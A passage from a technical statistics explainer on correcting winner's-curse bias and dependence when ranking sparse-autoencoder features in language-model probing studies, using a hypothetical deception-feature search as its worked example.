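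This is good evidence that a fitted mixture can work, and the comparison did not depend on which variants had replicated. But the test was fairly easy. In a sample that size, these parameters shrink a common variant's effect by only about 8 per cent, so even the uncorrected estimates would probably have given a slope near 0.9. The study also had hundreds of strong signals to learn the prior from, while a search for deception features may have only a handful.

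### Dawid's selection paradox

The shrinkage formulas do not depend on how a feature was selected. The deception feature's estimate shrinks to the same value whether the team chose it for having the largest estimate among four million features or named it in advance. The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it should not change because someone used the same data to choose what to estimate.

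Selection depends only on the estimates, so once they are known, learning that a feature was selected adds no information about its true effect. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) give the algebra for a threshold rule in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Selection multiplies the joint distribution of effect and estimate by 1 if the estimate qualifies and 0 if it doesn't, then rescales it. For any estimate that qualifies, the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator of the posterior and cancel, leaving the posterior unchanged.

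Senn (2008) checked the result by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. In each run, he drew ten true effects from a normal prior and estimated them by adding noise with four times the prior's variance. He recorded a random effect and its estimate in 500 runs, and the effect with the largest estimate in another 500. The winners had higher estimates, but the line predicting the true effect from the estimate had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, close to the theoretical slope of 0.2 in both cases.

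Frequentists object that this works only because the simulation drew its effects from the same prior that the analysis used. Senn's explanation of the paradox supports the objection. Anyone who states the prior exactly claims to know the distribution of all possible effects, so data on the nine rivals add no information about the tenth. A team that estimates its prior from the pool doesn't know that distribution. An error in the fitted tail affects the winner far more than a typical feature, and it can move the winner's d from 0.72 to 0.64, as the alternative priors in the worked example show.

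The paradox also requires that the estimates come from different features, each with its own true effect. Mudd and colleagues contrast this with testing one product change several times and keeping only the successful tests. There, the true effect is the same in every test, and the analysis has to model the selection. A probing team does something similar if it measures one feature on ten sets of prompts and enters only the highest d into the pool. Shrinkage would treat that d as an ordinary estimate with a standard error of 0.1 and correct it too little.

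### Which features may share a prior?

Efron's paper uses "relevance" for the question of which cases belong together. The worked example pooled 26 layers and ten concepts, but there is no strong reason to think real effects are equally common in all of them. Early layers may contain few features that respond to deception, and refusal may be much easier to detect than sycophancy.

The choice matters most for mid-sized estimates. If 1 per cent of the features in a group are real and τ is 0.3, an estimate of 0.45 shrinks to 0.39. With 0.1 per cent it shrinks to 0.30, and with 0.01 per cent to 0.09. The winner's estimate of 0.80 shrinks to 0.72 in all three cases, because an estimate that large almost certainly reflects a real effect. This result would change only if τ, the typical size of the real effects, differed between groups. With τ = 0.15, the winner's estimate would shrink to 0.55.

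Senn shows that grouping also removes much of the paradox. In his second model, the effects in a group share an average, which is itself uncertain, so a feature's rivals help to estimate it. In his example, the observed effect is 3, the rivals average 1, and the overall prior is centred on zero. Without groups, the posterior mean is 2 regardless of the rivals' effects. With 100 members in the group and all of the prior variation lying between groups, his formula gives about 1.0. If three quarters of the variation lies within groups, it gives 2.2, which is more than without grouping. An analyst can learn little from a single group's data about how the variation divides, and so has to supply much of the answer.

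The search has 260 groups, one for each combination of layer and concept, which makes the division easier to estimate. Each group contains 16,384 candidates. If 0.1 per cent are real, each group has only about 16 real effects, most of them hard to distinguish from noise, so fitting each group separately would be unstable. A reasonable compromise is to let each group have its own share of real features and its own τ, but shrink those values towards their averages over all groups. The team must define the groups before it sees the winner, because choosing the grouping that leaves a favourite feature with the largest d is another form of selection.

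Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, instead let the amount of shrinkage vary with each estimate. Their hybrid method replaces the prior variance τ² by

v = (x² + τ²) / 4

so that large estimates shrink less. With τ = 0.3, the deception feature would go from 0.80 to 0.76. They tested the method on 167 online experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Compared with the uncorrected estimates, shrinkage under one normal prior reduced the average distance from the repeated results by 12 per cent, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21 per cent. In their simulations, a single normal prior could do worse than no correction when a few true effects were very large.

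The hybrid method is risky for a search in which nearly everything is null. It treats a large estimate as a sign that large effects are plausible, but the largest of 4.26 million pure-noise estimates is about 0.51. Even with τ set to zero, the hybrid formula would shrink that estimate only to 0.44. A mixture prior is better suited because it accounts for how many estimates of that size noise alone would produce.

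### How shrinkage compares with the other corrections

Berman and colleagues compared shrinkage with sample splitting, bootstrap corrections, hybrid intervals and other methods in simulated experiments. Most had two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. Their recommendations for estimating the selected treatment's own true mean are:

| Gap between treatments (Cohen's d) | Bias | Squared error | Interval coverage |
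|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage | Sample splitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or no correction | Hybrid intervals |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | Ordinary intervals |

Cross-fitting selects on one half of the data and measures on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. It removes bias well but makes the estimate noisier, which is why it doesn't also have the lowest squared error. The recommendation of shrinkage at a gap of zero is less firm than it looks. According to the paper's conclusion, bootstrap correction has the lowest squared error when treatments are equal or nearly equal.

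The row for a gap of zero is the closest match for the deception feature, whose lead over the runner-up is only about 0.14 standard errors. With 100 participants, the last row's gap of 0.8 is four standard errors. That row doesn't imply that a feature with d = 0.80 needs no correction, because d in these simulations is the distance between the two treatments, whereas a feature's d is the distance between two classes of text.

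The researchers also matched a simulation to experiments on Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing web pages, where they estimated that 82 per cent of treatments had no effect. For two to ten treatments, they recommend cross-fitting to reduce bias, shrinkage to reduce squared error, and, for coverage, intervals based on empirical likelihood, a method that does not assume normal data. Shrinkage had the lowest squared error when there were few treatments, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number grew.

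These simulations are an imperfect guide to a search through millions of features. Their shrinkage method uses a single normal prior and estimates its variance from two to ten treatments. Berman and colleagues list the noise in that estimate as one of the method's main limitations, along with the risk of over-shrinking the effect of a treatment that really is far better than the rest. A large feature search largely solves the noise problem but makes over-shrinking much worse, because a single normal prior would cut the deception feature's d from 0.80 to 0.007.

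## How shared data and correlated directions make the tests dependent

Efron's formula, the noise maxima in the worked example and several of the intervals assume that the errors in the candidates' effect sizes are independent. No real feature search satisfies that assumption, because researchers measure all the features on the same prompts and many of the features respond to the same properties of the text. This dependence usually makes the winner's curse smaller than the independent calculation implies, though often only slightly. It also gives the estimates a common error that can't be detected from the ranking.

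### Why shared prompts link the errors

Suppose the 200 deceptive prompts happen to include more long dialogues than usual. Every feature that is more active in long dialogues then gets an inflated effect size, and these features move up the ranking together. The same problem arises in studies that measure several outcomes on the same people. According to *Gleser & Olkin (2009)*, a documentation page for the statistics package metafor, effect sizes are not independent if any of the same individuals contribute to them.

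How strongly two errors are linked follows from a short calculation. Let D_i and D_j be the differences in class means for features i and j. Different prompts are independent of one another, so averaging over n prompts divides the covariance of the two activations by n, and the contributions of the two classes add up:

Cov(D_i, D_j) = c₁/n₁ + c₀/n₀

Var(D_i) = s²_i1/n₁ + s²_i0/n₀

Here c₁ and c₀ are the covariances between the two features' activations within each class, and s_i1 and s_i0 are the standard deviations of feature i. If the within-class correlation r and the standard deviations are the same in both classes, then c₁ = c₀ = r·s_i·s_j, and

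Corr(D_i, D_j) = r·s_i·s_j·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / [s_i·s_j·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)] = r

The sampling correlation between the two estimates equals the within-class correlation between the two features. The number of prompts cancels, so a larger sample makes the errors smaller but leaves them just as correlated. The result still holds if the features' standard deviations differ between the classes, as long as both change by the same factor.

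Cohen's d adds a small complication, because the team also estimates the standard deviation it divides by. *Correlations between standardized mean differences* gives an approximation that, for two classes, becomes

Cov(d_i, d_j) ≈ r·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) + r²·d_i·d_j / [2(n₁ + n₀ − 2)]

The second term is zero for features with no effect. For the two leading deception features, with d near 0.8 and r = 0.5, the estimates would have a correlation of 0.48.

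The team has to subtract each class's mean before computing r. Otherwise, two features with d = 2 and no within-class correlation would show a correlation of 0.5 across all the prompts, because both are more active on deceptive ones. Geneticists take the same precaution. *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* describes CAMERA, a method that estimates the correlation between genes from the residuals of a regression and uses it to approximate the correlation between test statistics.

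Only the activations of two features can show whether they share their errors. The directions that the SAE assigns to features can be compared without running any prompts, but *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this comparison can fail completely. In one of its two constructions, two features have the same direction but are never active together, because one is active only when a signal is weak and the other only when it is strong. In the other construction, two features have perpendicular directions but always have the same activation. Both constructions reconstruct the model's activations perfectly.

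### Neighbouring layers

The worked example counts the model's 26 layers as separate searches. But in most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so much of what one layer holds is still there in the next. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in the larger models of OPT, an older family, the cosine similarity between a block's input and output was close to 1, because the block adds a vector much smaller than the one it receives. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracted each layer's average activation before comparing neighbouring layers, and found that their similarity rose with model size.

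*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. However, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compared features in consecutive layers and found that many of the similarities were close to zero. A deception feature at layer 12 may therefore have a near-copy at layer 13 and almost nothing in common with the other 16,383 features there.

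Similar labels are weak evidence that two features are near-copies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined two coffee features in Llama 3.1, one at layer 18 and one at layer 29. The layer 29 feature was also active on the word "coffin", so adding a few prompts with that word would change its estimated effect size but might not change the layer 18 feature's.

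### Splitting, absorption and hedging

One SAE often has several features for the same concept. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several more specific ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a case in GPT-2 small where information about the position of a name was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts.

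If such fragments are active on separate prompts, their errors have a slightly negative correlation. For two on/off features that are each active on a share p of the prompts and never together, the correlation is −p/(1 − p), or about −0.01 when p is 1 per cent. Fragments that are active on different words of the same prompt can be positively correlated across prompts once the team averages over tokens or takes the highest activation.

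Researchers disagree about how common feature splitting is. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, the largest of which had about 131,000 features. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs and reappeared in even larger ones.

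Absorption removes the positive correlation that a general feature would otherwise have with a more specific one. The general feature is inactive wherever the specific one is active, because the SAE's sparsity penalty is lower when it uses one feature instead of two. In the survey's example from Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S is inactive on "short", which has its own feature. Suppose a general feature should be active on 20 per cent of prompts and a specific one on 5 per cent, all within that 20 per cent. As on/off features, they would have a correlation of 0.46 without absorption and −0.10 with complete absorption.

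Hedging, in which an SAE with too little capacity blends features that tend to occur together, works in the opposite direction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed a closely related effect with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. The first tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE that could use two features per input learned all five correctly, but one limited to an average of 1.8 mixed part of the first feature into each of the other four. This shared part should make the errors positively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features.

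Some features also form families that are active together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for these families as blocks in the table of which features co-occur. Within a block, specific features co-occurred with their general parent but rarely with each other.

### Overlapping concepts, shared training data and one SAE

The ten concepts in the worked example probably overlap too. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists features that harmful requests activate in Llama 3.1, including lying and spoofing at layer 3, hoaxes at layer 7, fraud and hiding evidence at layer 11, and evasion at layer 15. Li and colleagues see the layers as complementary, which may be right, but a dataset labelled "deception" and one labelled "fraud" would both activate many of these features and probably share some prompts.

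Shared prompts make the results dependent even when the concepts are unrelated. Suppose the team uses the same 200 neutral prompts as the contrast class for every concept. If each concept has its own prompts with the property and the spreads are equal, the errors for one feature on any two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, because half of each error's variance comes from the neutral prompts. If each concept's contrast class instead consists of the prompts for the other nine, the correlation is −0.11.

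Training probes on the same prompts also makes their results dependent. If the team fits one probe on 16 features and another on 32 using the same prompts, an odd prompt can distort the weights of both. Testing them on fresh prompts does not remove this distortion. It is part of the true performance of these two fitted probes, but it is a shared error when the team uses them to draw conclusions about the method that produced them.

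All of an SAE's features come from the same training corpus and training run. This adds no sampling error to a claim about that particular SAE, because its features are already fixed when the team draws its prompts, but it does matter for a claim about the model. Suvorikova and colleagues compared how well SAEs from different random seeds matched on two topics. With five seeds, the standard error from the choice of seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. The choice of corpus also matters. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, SAEs trained on different corpora shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

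### Equal correlation shrinks the bias

Tan, Simon and Witten worked out what dependence does to the winner's curse in the simplest case, where every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. When ρ is positive, each error can be written as

error of candidate j = σ · (√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε_j)

where Z is a normal draw common to all candidates and each ε_j is the candidate's own. The common part raises or lowers all the estimates by the same amount, so it cannot affect which candidate wins. It also averages to zero over repeated samples. Only the candidates' own parts contribute to the selection bias, and their standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the full error. For candidates with equal true effects, Tan and colleagues therefore get

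selection bias with correlation ρ = √(1 − ρ) × selection bias with independent errors

This is the factor that appeared earlier in the formula for choosing among ten probe settings. Applied to a search of 4.26 million pure-noise candidates, it gives:

| Correlation between all errors | Expected largest estimate, in standard errors | As Cohen's d | Standard deviation of that d over repeated searches |
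|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.14 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the drawback. With independent errors, the largest estimate in a pure-noise list is almost the same in every search, so the team knows how much to subtract. At ρ = 0.9 the average inflation is much smaller, but the shared error can shift every feature's estimate, including the winner's, by 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction. A team could easily mistake such a shift for a real difference between the classes. The shift also causes errors in methods that learn from the whole pool, such as empirical Bayes. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) warns that correlations can grossly distort empirical Bayes estimates.

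Ignoring the correlation leads to overcorrection. At ρ = 0.9, a team that subtracted the bias calculated for independent errors would reduce its winning estimate by 0.51, when the correct reduction is 0.16. Tan and colleagues simulated 500 features, most of them with no effect, and corrected the 50 most extreme estimates using biases they had computed in advance. When all pairs had a correlation of 0.8, using the biases for independent errors made the squared error 2.4 times as large as with no correction, while using the biases for the true correlation reduced it to 0.59 times the uncorrected error.

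### Correlation that comes in blocks

Most pairs of SAE features are rarely active on the same prompt, so most correlations are probably near zero, with high values confined to families of related features and near-copies in neighbouring layers. A single correlation for all pairs therefore describes them poorly. Dependence limited to such groups has little effect on the largest noise estimate.

Suppose every feature in the worked example has a counterpart in each of the 26 layers. For one concept, the 26 versions form a block with equal correlations inside it, and different blocks are independent. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests whose largest noise estimate would be about as large:

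| Correlation within each block of 26 | Effective number of tests | Expected largest estimate, in standard errors | As Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26 million | 5.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | about 4.1 million | 5.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | about 1.6 million | 4.96 | 0.50 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 163,840 | 4.49 | 0.45 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, each block counts as about ten separate tests, because extreme errors seldom coincide. If one of two errors is more than five standard errors above zero, the probability that the other is too is only 0.3 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and a little under 25 per cent at 0.9. Correlation between neighbouring layers is therefore little reason to reduce the count of candidates by much.

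The effective number also depends on what the team wants to know. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, a study of gene activity, tested the average change across 1,538 transcripts with an average correlation of 0.185. Correlation inflates the variance of such an average by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ̄

where m is the number of transcripts and ρ̄ their average correlation. The factor here is 285, so for the average the transcripts carry as much information as 5.4 independent ones. But if all pairs had that correlation, the largest noise estimate would be about as high as among 500 independent tests. A team that borrowed the figure of 5.4 to correct its winner would leave most of the inflation in place.

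A similar formula applies to the number of false positives. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* shows that correlation doesn't change the expected number but increases its variance, which here depends on the correlation between the events of passing the threshold. False positives therefore tend to occur together. If a noise feature at layer 12 reaches the top 20 by luck, its near-copies at layers 11 and 13 are the most likely to reach it too, so agreement across layers is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

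Less regular patterns of correlation give results between those in the two tables. In another simulation, Tan and colleagues arranged the 500 features in five blocks, with a correlation of 0.8 within each block and lower correlations between blocks that were further apart, much as one might expect of layers. Correcting as if the errors were independent gave 1.06 times the squared error of no correction, compared with 0.42 times when the correction used the right dependence.

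### Correlated errors, correlated effects and shared bias

The errors in two estimated effects are correlated if they would tend to rise and fall together across new samples of prompts from the same source. Features with similar true effects need not have correlated errors. For example, the fragments of a split deception feature may all have a true d near 0.5 but almost unrelated errors. Features that track prompt length can have strongly correlated errors even with no true effect, provided that deceptive and honest prompts from that source do not differ in length.

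Selection overstates the winner's effect more when other features have similar true effects, but correlated errors reduce this bias. Suppose the winning deception feature has versions in ten neighbouring layers, all with the same true d. If their errors were independent, the largest of the ten estimates would be too high by 0.15 on average, and correcting the winner's observed 0.80 would give an estimate of about 0.65. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average overstatement is only 0.05, and the corrected estimate is 0.75.

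Tan and colleagues also show that when the true effects form well-separated clusters, the bias at the top depends only on the correlations within the top cluster. A team with a strong signal can therefore ignore most of the trillions of feature pairs in its pool and use only the within-class correlations among its top hundred features, which it can compute in seconds.

Positive correlation between the errors also makes it easier to distinguish the winner from its runner-up. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which falls from 0.14 for independent errors to 0.045 at ρ = 0.9. Even then, the winner's lead of 0.02 would be less than half a standard error.

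A flaw in the dataset can also raise many estimates together, for instance if the deceptive prompts are always longer than the others. But this bias stays the same size when the team draws more prompts in the same way. The estimates converge to a value that includes the bias, so neither the factor √(1 − ρ) nor an effective number of tests accounts for it.

### Rarely active features and the normal curve

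All these calculations assume normal errors. As with the Bonferroni intervals, this assumption is least reliable in the far tails and for rarely active features. *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, by Fan, Hall and Yao, proves that normal calibration of N tests on n observations stays accurate if log N grows more slowly than the cube root of n. With 4.26 million candidates and 200 observations, log N is 15.3 and the cube root of n is 5.8. The theorem concerns growth rates and sets no exact limit, but it does not clearly cover a search of this size.

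Unequal classes, such as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 61 failed and 239 successful prompts, make the problem much worse. Suppose a feature unrelated to failure is active, at equal strength, on five of the 300 prompts. All five would be failures by chance for about 3 in 10,000 such features. Each of those features would have a d of 0.66, about 4.6 standard errors above zero. Under a normal curve, the probability of a value that high is only about 2 in a million.

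Equal class sizes limit how large d can be for rarely active features. With 200 prompts in each class, a feature that is active on only five prompts cannot have a d above about 0.23, even if all five are in the same class. Its estimate is still far from normally distributed, but it is too small to reach the top of the list.

Rarely active features can also be more dependent than their correlation coefficient suggests. If two features are active on the same few unusual prompts, their most extreme errors occur together. The effective numbers above assume normally distributed errors, whose extremes are less closely linked. Resampling whole prompts preserves the dependence but does not guarantee that intervals will have the intended coverage. In a synthetic test by Suvorikova and colleagues, intervals from resampled documents contained the true values 94.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time, close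 to the intended 95 per cent. In a separate test with rare documents that strongly affected the estimates, coverage fell well below 95 per cent.

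## Which corrections remain valid when the tests are dependent

Bonferroni intervals and clean splits stay valid however the features' errors are related. The other corrections need independence or some knowledge of the relationship:

| Correction | Assumption about dependence | What goes wrong if it is false | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts or a clean split | None about the features, but the two sets of prompts must be independent | The winner keeps part of its discovery error | Overconfidence |
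| Bonferroni intervals | None | Nothing, but positive correlation makes the allowance larger than necessary | Needless width |
| FCR intervals | Independence, or a certain positive dependence | More than 5 per cent of reported intervals may miss | Overconfidence |
| Conditional intervals, with or without added noise | Known covariance between the winner's error and the others | The cut-off is in the wrong place | Either |
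| Simple bootstrap of the bias at each rank | Independence | The correction subtracts too much | Overconfidence in an estimate that is too low |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | Independence, when fitting the prior | Shared errors distort the fitted prior | Either |

### FCR and conditional intervals

Statisticians call the positive dependence that FCR intervals allow PRDS. Roughly, it requires that a higher estimate for one feature never makes high estimates for the others less likely. SAE features can violate this, because absorption and shared contrast prompts produce some negative correlations. As Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure still works under any dependence if the team divides each interval's error allowance by

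ℓ_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This sum is about 15.8 for the 4.26 million candidates in the worked example. For a list of 20 features, it raises the multiplier from 5.17 to 5.66 standard errors, against 5.70 for Bonferroni. With 15 features or fewer, the adjusted FCR intervals are wider than Bonferroni's and provide a weaker guarantee, so Bonferroni is the better choice for a list that short.

For conditional intervals, the correlation can change the answer completely. If the winner's and runner-up's errors have correlation ρ, the winner's distribution has its cut-off at

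X_w − (X_w − l) / (1 − ρ)

where l is the runner-up's estimate. With independent errors, the cut-off is l itself, 0.78, which gave the deception feature its interval from −1.05 to 0.95. If the runner-up is a near-copy from the next layer with ρ = 0.9, the gap of 0.02 counts as 0.20. The cut-off falls to 0.60, and the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.00. This happens only if no other feature is close. A third feature at 0.75 with unrelated errors would put the cut-off back at 0.75 and the lower end at 0.05. The team therefore needs the winner's correlation with every serious rival, which it can estimate from the same 400 prompts.

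### A bootstrap that keeps the dependence

Tan and colleagues avoid modelling the correlations by resampling whole observations, which in a feature search are whole prompts:

1. Compute d for every candidate on the original prompts.
2. Draw 200 deceptive prompts and 200 honest ones with replacement, keeping the activations of all features on each prompt together.
3. Compute every d again and rank the candidates. At each rank k, record how far the new d exceeds the same feature's original d.
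4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the differences at each rank:

   β̂_k = average of [ d*₍k₎ − d_j(k) ]

   where d*₍k₎ is the k-th largest new estimate and d_j(k) is the original estimate of the feature that produced it.
5. Subtract β̂₁ from the winner's original estimate, β̂₂ from the runner-up's, and so on.

In each resample, the original estimates serve as the true effects, so the team can measure the bias. Estimates for features that are active on the same prompts rise and fall together because every feature uses the same resampled prompts. If several concepts share neutral prompts, the team should draw those prompts once per resample and use them for all the concepts. It should also draw related prompts as a unit. If the team stores the activations, it only has to run the language model once.

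In the equal-correlation simulation with 500 features, Tan and colleagues compared this bootstrap with methods that assume independence. The table gives the squared error for the 50 most extreme estimates relative to no correction, so values above 1 mean that the correction did harm:

| Method | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of whole observations | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
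| Bootstrap that assumes independence | 0.12 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| Tweedie's formula | 0.17 | 1.04 | 8.76 |

Bootstrapping whole observations lost no accuracy when the features were independent, and it was the only one of the three methods that helped at a correlation of 0.8. Another simulation, closer to a probing study, compared two groups of 40 with different correlations between features in each group. Bootstrapping whole observations had a relative error of 0.56, compared with 0.66 for a version that simulated normal data using one pooled covariance for both groups and 2.28 for Tweedie's formula.

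The advantage was much smaller on real data. Tan and colleagues used the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer, and repeatedly split the men into halves. They corrected the 30 most extreme estimates from one half and compared them with the other half. The sum of squared differences was 259 with no correction, 71 with Tweedie's formula, and 55 with both the bootstrap of whole observations and the bootstrap that assumed independence. In lung cancer data, the two bootstraps gave 59 and 63. Correcting at all mattered far more than modelling the dependence, and the same is probably true in a feature search where most pairs of features are nearly uncorrelated.

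The bootstrap corrects too little when most features have no effect. The original estimates are more spread out than the true effects, so noise has less influence on which feature wins in the resamples than in the original search. In a search of pure noise with independent errors, the bootstrap would estimate the bias as 0.36 instead of 0.51, and the winner's corrected d would still be about 0.15. The procedure also gives only a corrected estimate. An interval requires the quantiles of the differences at each rank, as in Morrison and Simon's version.

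### Shuffling the labels for all features at once

Max-statistic permutation tests whether the winner could have come from noise. The team shuffles the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the prompts, uses the same shuffle for every feature, computes every d and keeps only the largest absolute value. After B shuffles with largest values M₁, …, M_B, the corrected p-value for feature j is

p_j = (1 + number of M_b that are at least |d_j|) / (B + 1)

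The activations never change, so the shuffled data keep all the correlations between features. According to *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016), using these correlations is the main reason such methods improve on Bonferroni. The improvement may still be small in a feature search. If all 26 layers held exact copies of the same features, the threshold for d in the worked example would fall only from 0.57 to about 0.51.

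A larger benefit is that the method does not rely on the normal distribution. Bonferroni needs probabilities from the far tail of each feature's distribution, whereas this method only needs the cutoff for the top 5 per cent of one distribution, that of the largest value. About 1,000 shuffles are enough to estimate it. The shuffles also reproduce the odd behaviour of rarely active features, but a few such features can raise the threshold for all the others, so discarding them beforehand still helps.

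*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied the method to the language model Mistral-7B. It scored 1,089 locations, mostly attention heads (components that move information between tokens), by the rank correlation between the distances separating demographic groups in the activations and the groups' differences in opinion surveys. Scores were computed separately for six types of group. In shuffled data, the 95th percentile of the best head's score was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type. The best head in the real data exceeded this threshold for all six types.

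Robbani also measured the selected heads on held-out data. For groups defined by age and party, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, although the corrected p-value was 0.016. These heads probably do carry some information, as the permutation test indicated, but the test does not correct the size of the score.

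The test's guarantee is simplest when no feature has an effect, because shuffling creates that situation. If some effects are real, the usual justification is subset pivotality. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) defines it as the condition that the joint distribution of the test statistics for the null features does not depend on the remaining statistics. Under this condition, the shuffled data give a valid threshold for the null features no matter which other features have real effects. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall--Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

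If a null feature has the same mean in both classes but a different spread, the shuffles give the right standard error only when the classes are the same size. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have 61 failed and 239 successful prompts. If a feature's standard deviation were twice as large on the failed prompts, its true standard error would be about 1.45 times the one estimated from the shuffles, and the test would produce too many false positives.

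### Intervals from e-values

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Such a statistic can reach 20 at most 5 per cent of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. To build an interval, the team computes an e-value E(θ) for every possible true effect θ and keeps the values that the data do not contradict too strongly:

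interval at level 1 − α = all θ for which E(θ) < 1/α

For a normal estimate X with standard error σ, one suitable e-value is

E(θ) = ½ exp(λz − λ²/2) + ½ exp(−λz − λ²/2), where z = (X − θ)/σ

The team must choose the number λ before seeing the data.

Xu and colleagues report an interval for each of R selected features at level 1 − αR/m, as in the ordinary FCR procedure, and prove that the FCR is at most α under any dependence and any selection rule. The interval for feature j misses only if the e-value E_j(θ_j) is at least m/(αR). The miss indicator, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, is therefore at most E_j(θ_j) × αR/m. Each miss adds 1/R to the share of reported intervals that miss, so R cancels and feature j contributes at most E_j(θ_j) × α/m to that share. The expected value of E_j(θ_j) is at most 1, so the expected contributions of all m features sum to at most α. Summing expected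 values is valid under any dependence between the features.

The next table compares the multipliers in the worked example, in standard errors, if the team decides in advance how many features to report and chooses the best λ for that number:

| Features reported | FCR, assuming independence | FCR, any dependence | E-value intervals | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.70 | 6.16 | 6.16 | 5.70 |
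| 20 | 5.17 | 5.66 | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| 1,000 | 4.38 | 4.95 | 4.91 | 5.70 |

E-value intervals are thus almost as wide as Benjamini and Yekutieli's intervals for arbitrary dependence, and are narrower than Bonferroni intervals only for lists of 15 or more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowest intervals for normal estimates do not come from e-values. Their method does better when the starting intervals already come from e-values. In simulations with bounded data and intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality, its intervals were nearly the same width as those from the ordinary FCR procedure under independence. In 263 product experiments at Twitter, with a target FCR of 10 per cent, the e-value intervals justified releasing a change in 127 experiments, compared with 122 for the older procedure.

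A probing team could report AUC, which is bounded between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, even for features that are zero on most texts. With 200 prompts per class and 20 reported features, the interval's half-width is about 0.20. An AUC of 0.71, roughly equivalent to a d of 0.80, would get an interval from 0.51 to 0.91. This interval is wide, but it is valid for any dependence, any distribution of activations and even a selection step that nobody can write down, such as GPT-4o's ratings. E-values allow some freedom in choosing the error level after seeing the data, and *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) develops this use further.

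### Knockoffs for SAE features

The knockoffs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* also take the correlations between features into account. The study starts with the 32,768 SAE features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, so the study keeps only the 512 features with the highest average activation. It then proceeds as follows:

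1. Generate an artificial copy of each feature from a normal distribution, without using the labels, so that the copies have the same means and covariances as the originals.
2. Fit one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W_j = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its copy|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which

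   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

   and select every feature with W_j ≥ t.

A feature that adds no information is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of false selections. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The study concludes that the other three quarters of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations.

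The number selected is plausible, but the guarantee behind it requires the true joint distribution of the features. According to the abstract, the method uses a Gaussian surrogate, whereas according to the introduction it makes no assumption of normality. SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero, and two of the study's top ten are active on only 5 to 7 per cent of sentences. A normal copy of such a feature takes negative values and almost never equals zero, so it doesn't match the feature's distribution. The 10 per cent target is therefore approximate, and the study doesn't measure how far off it is.

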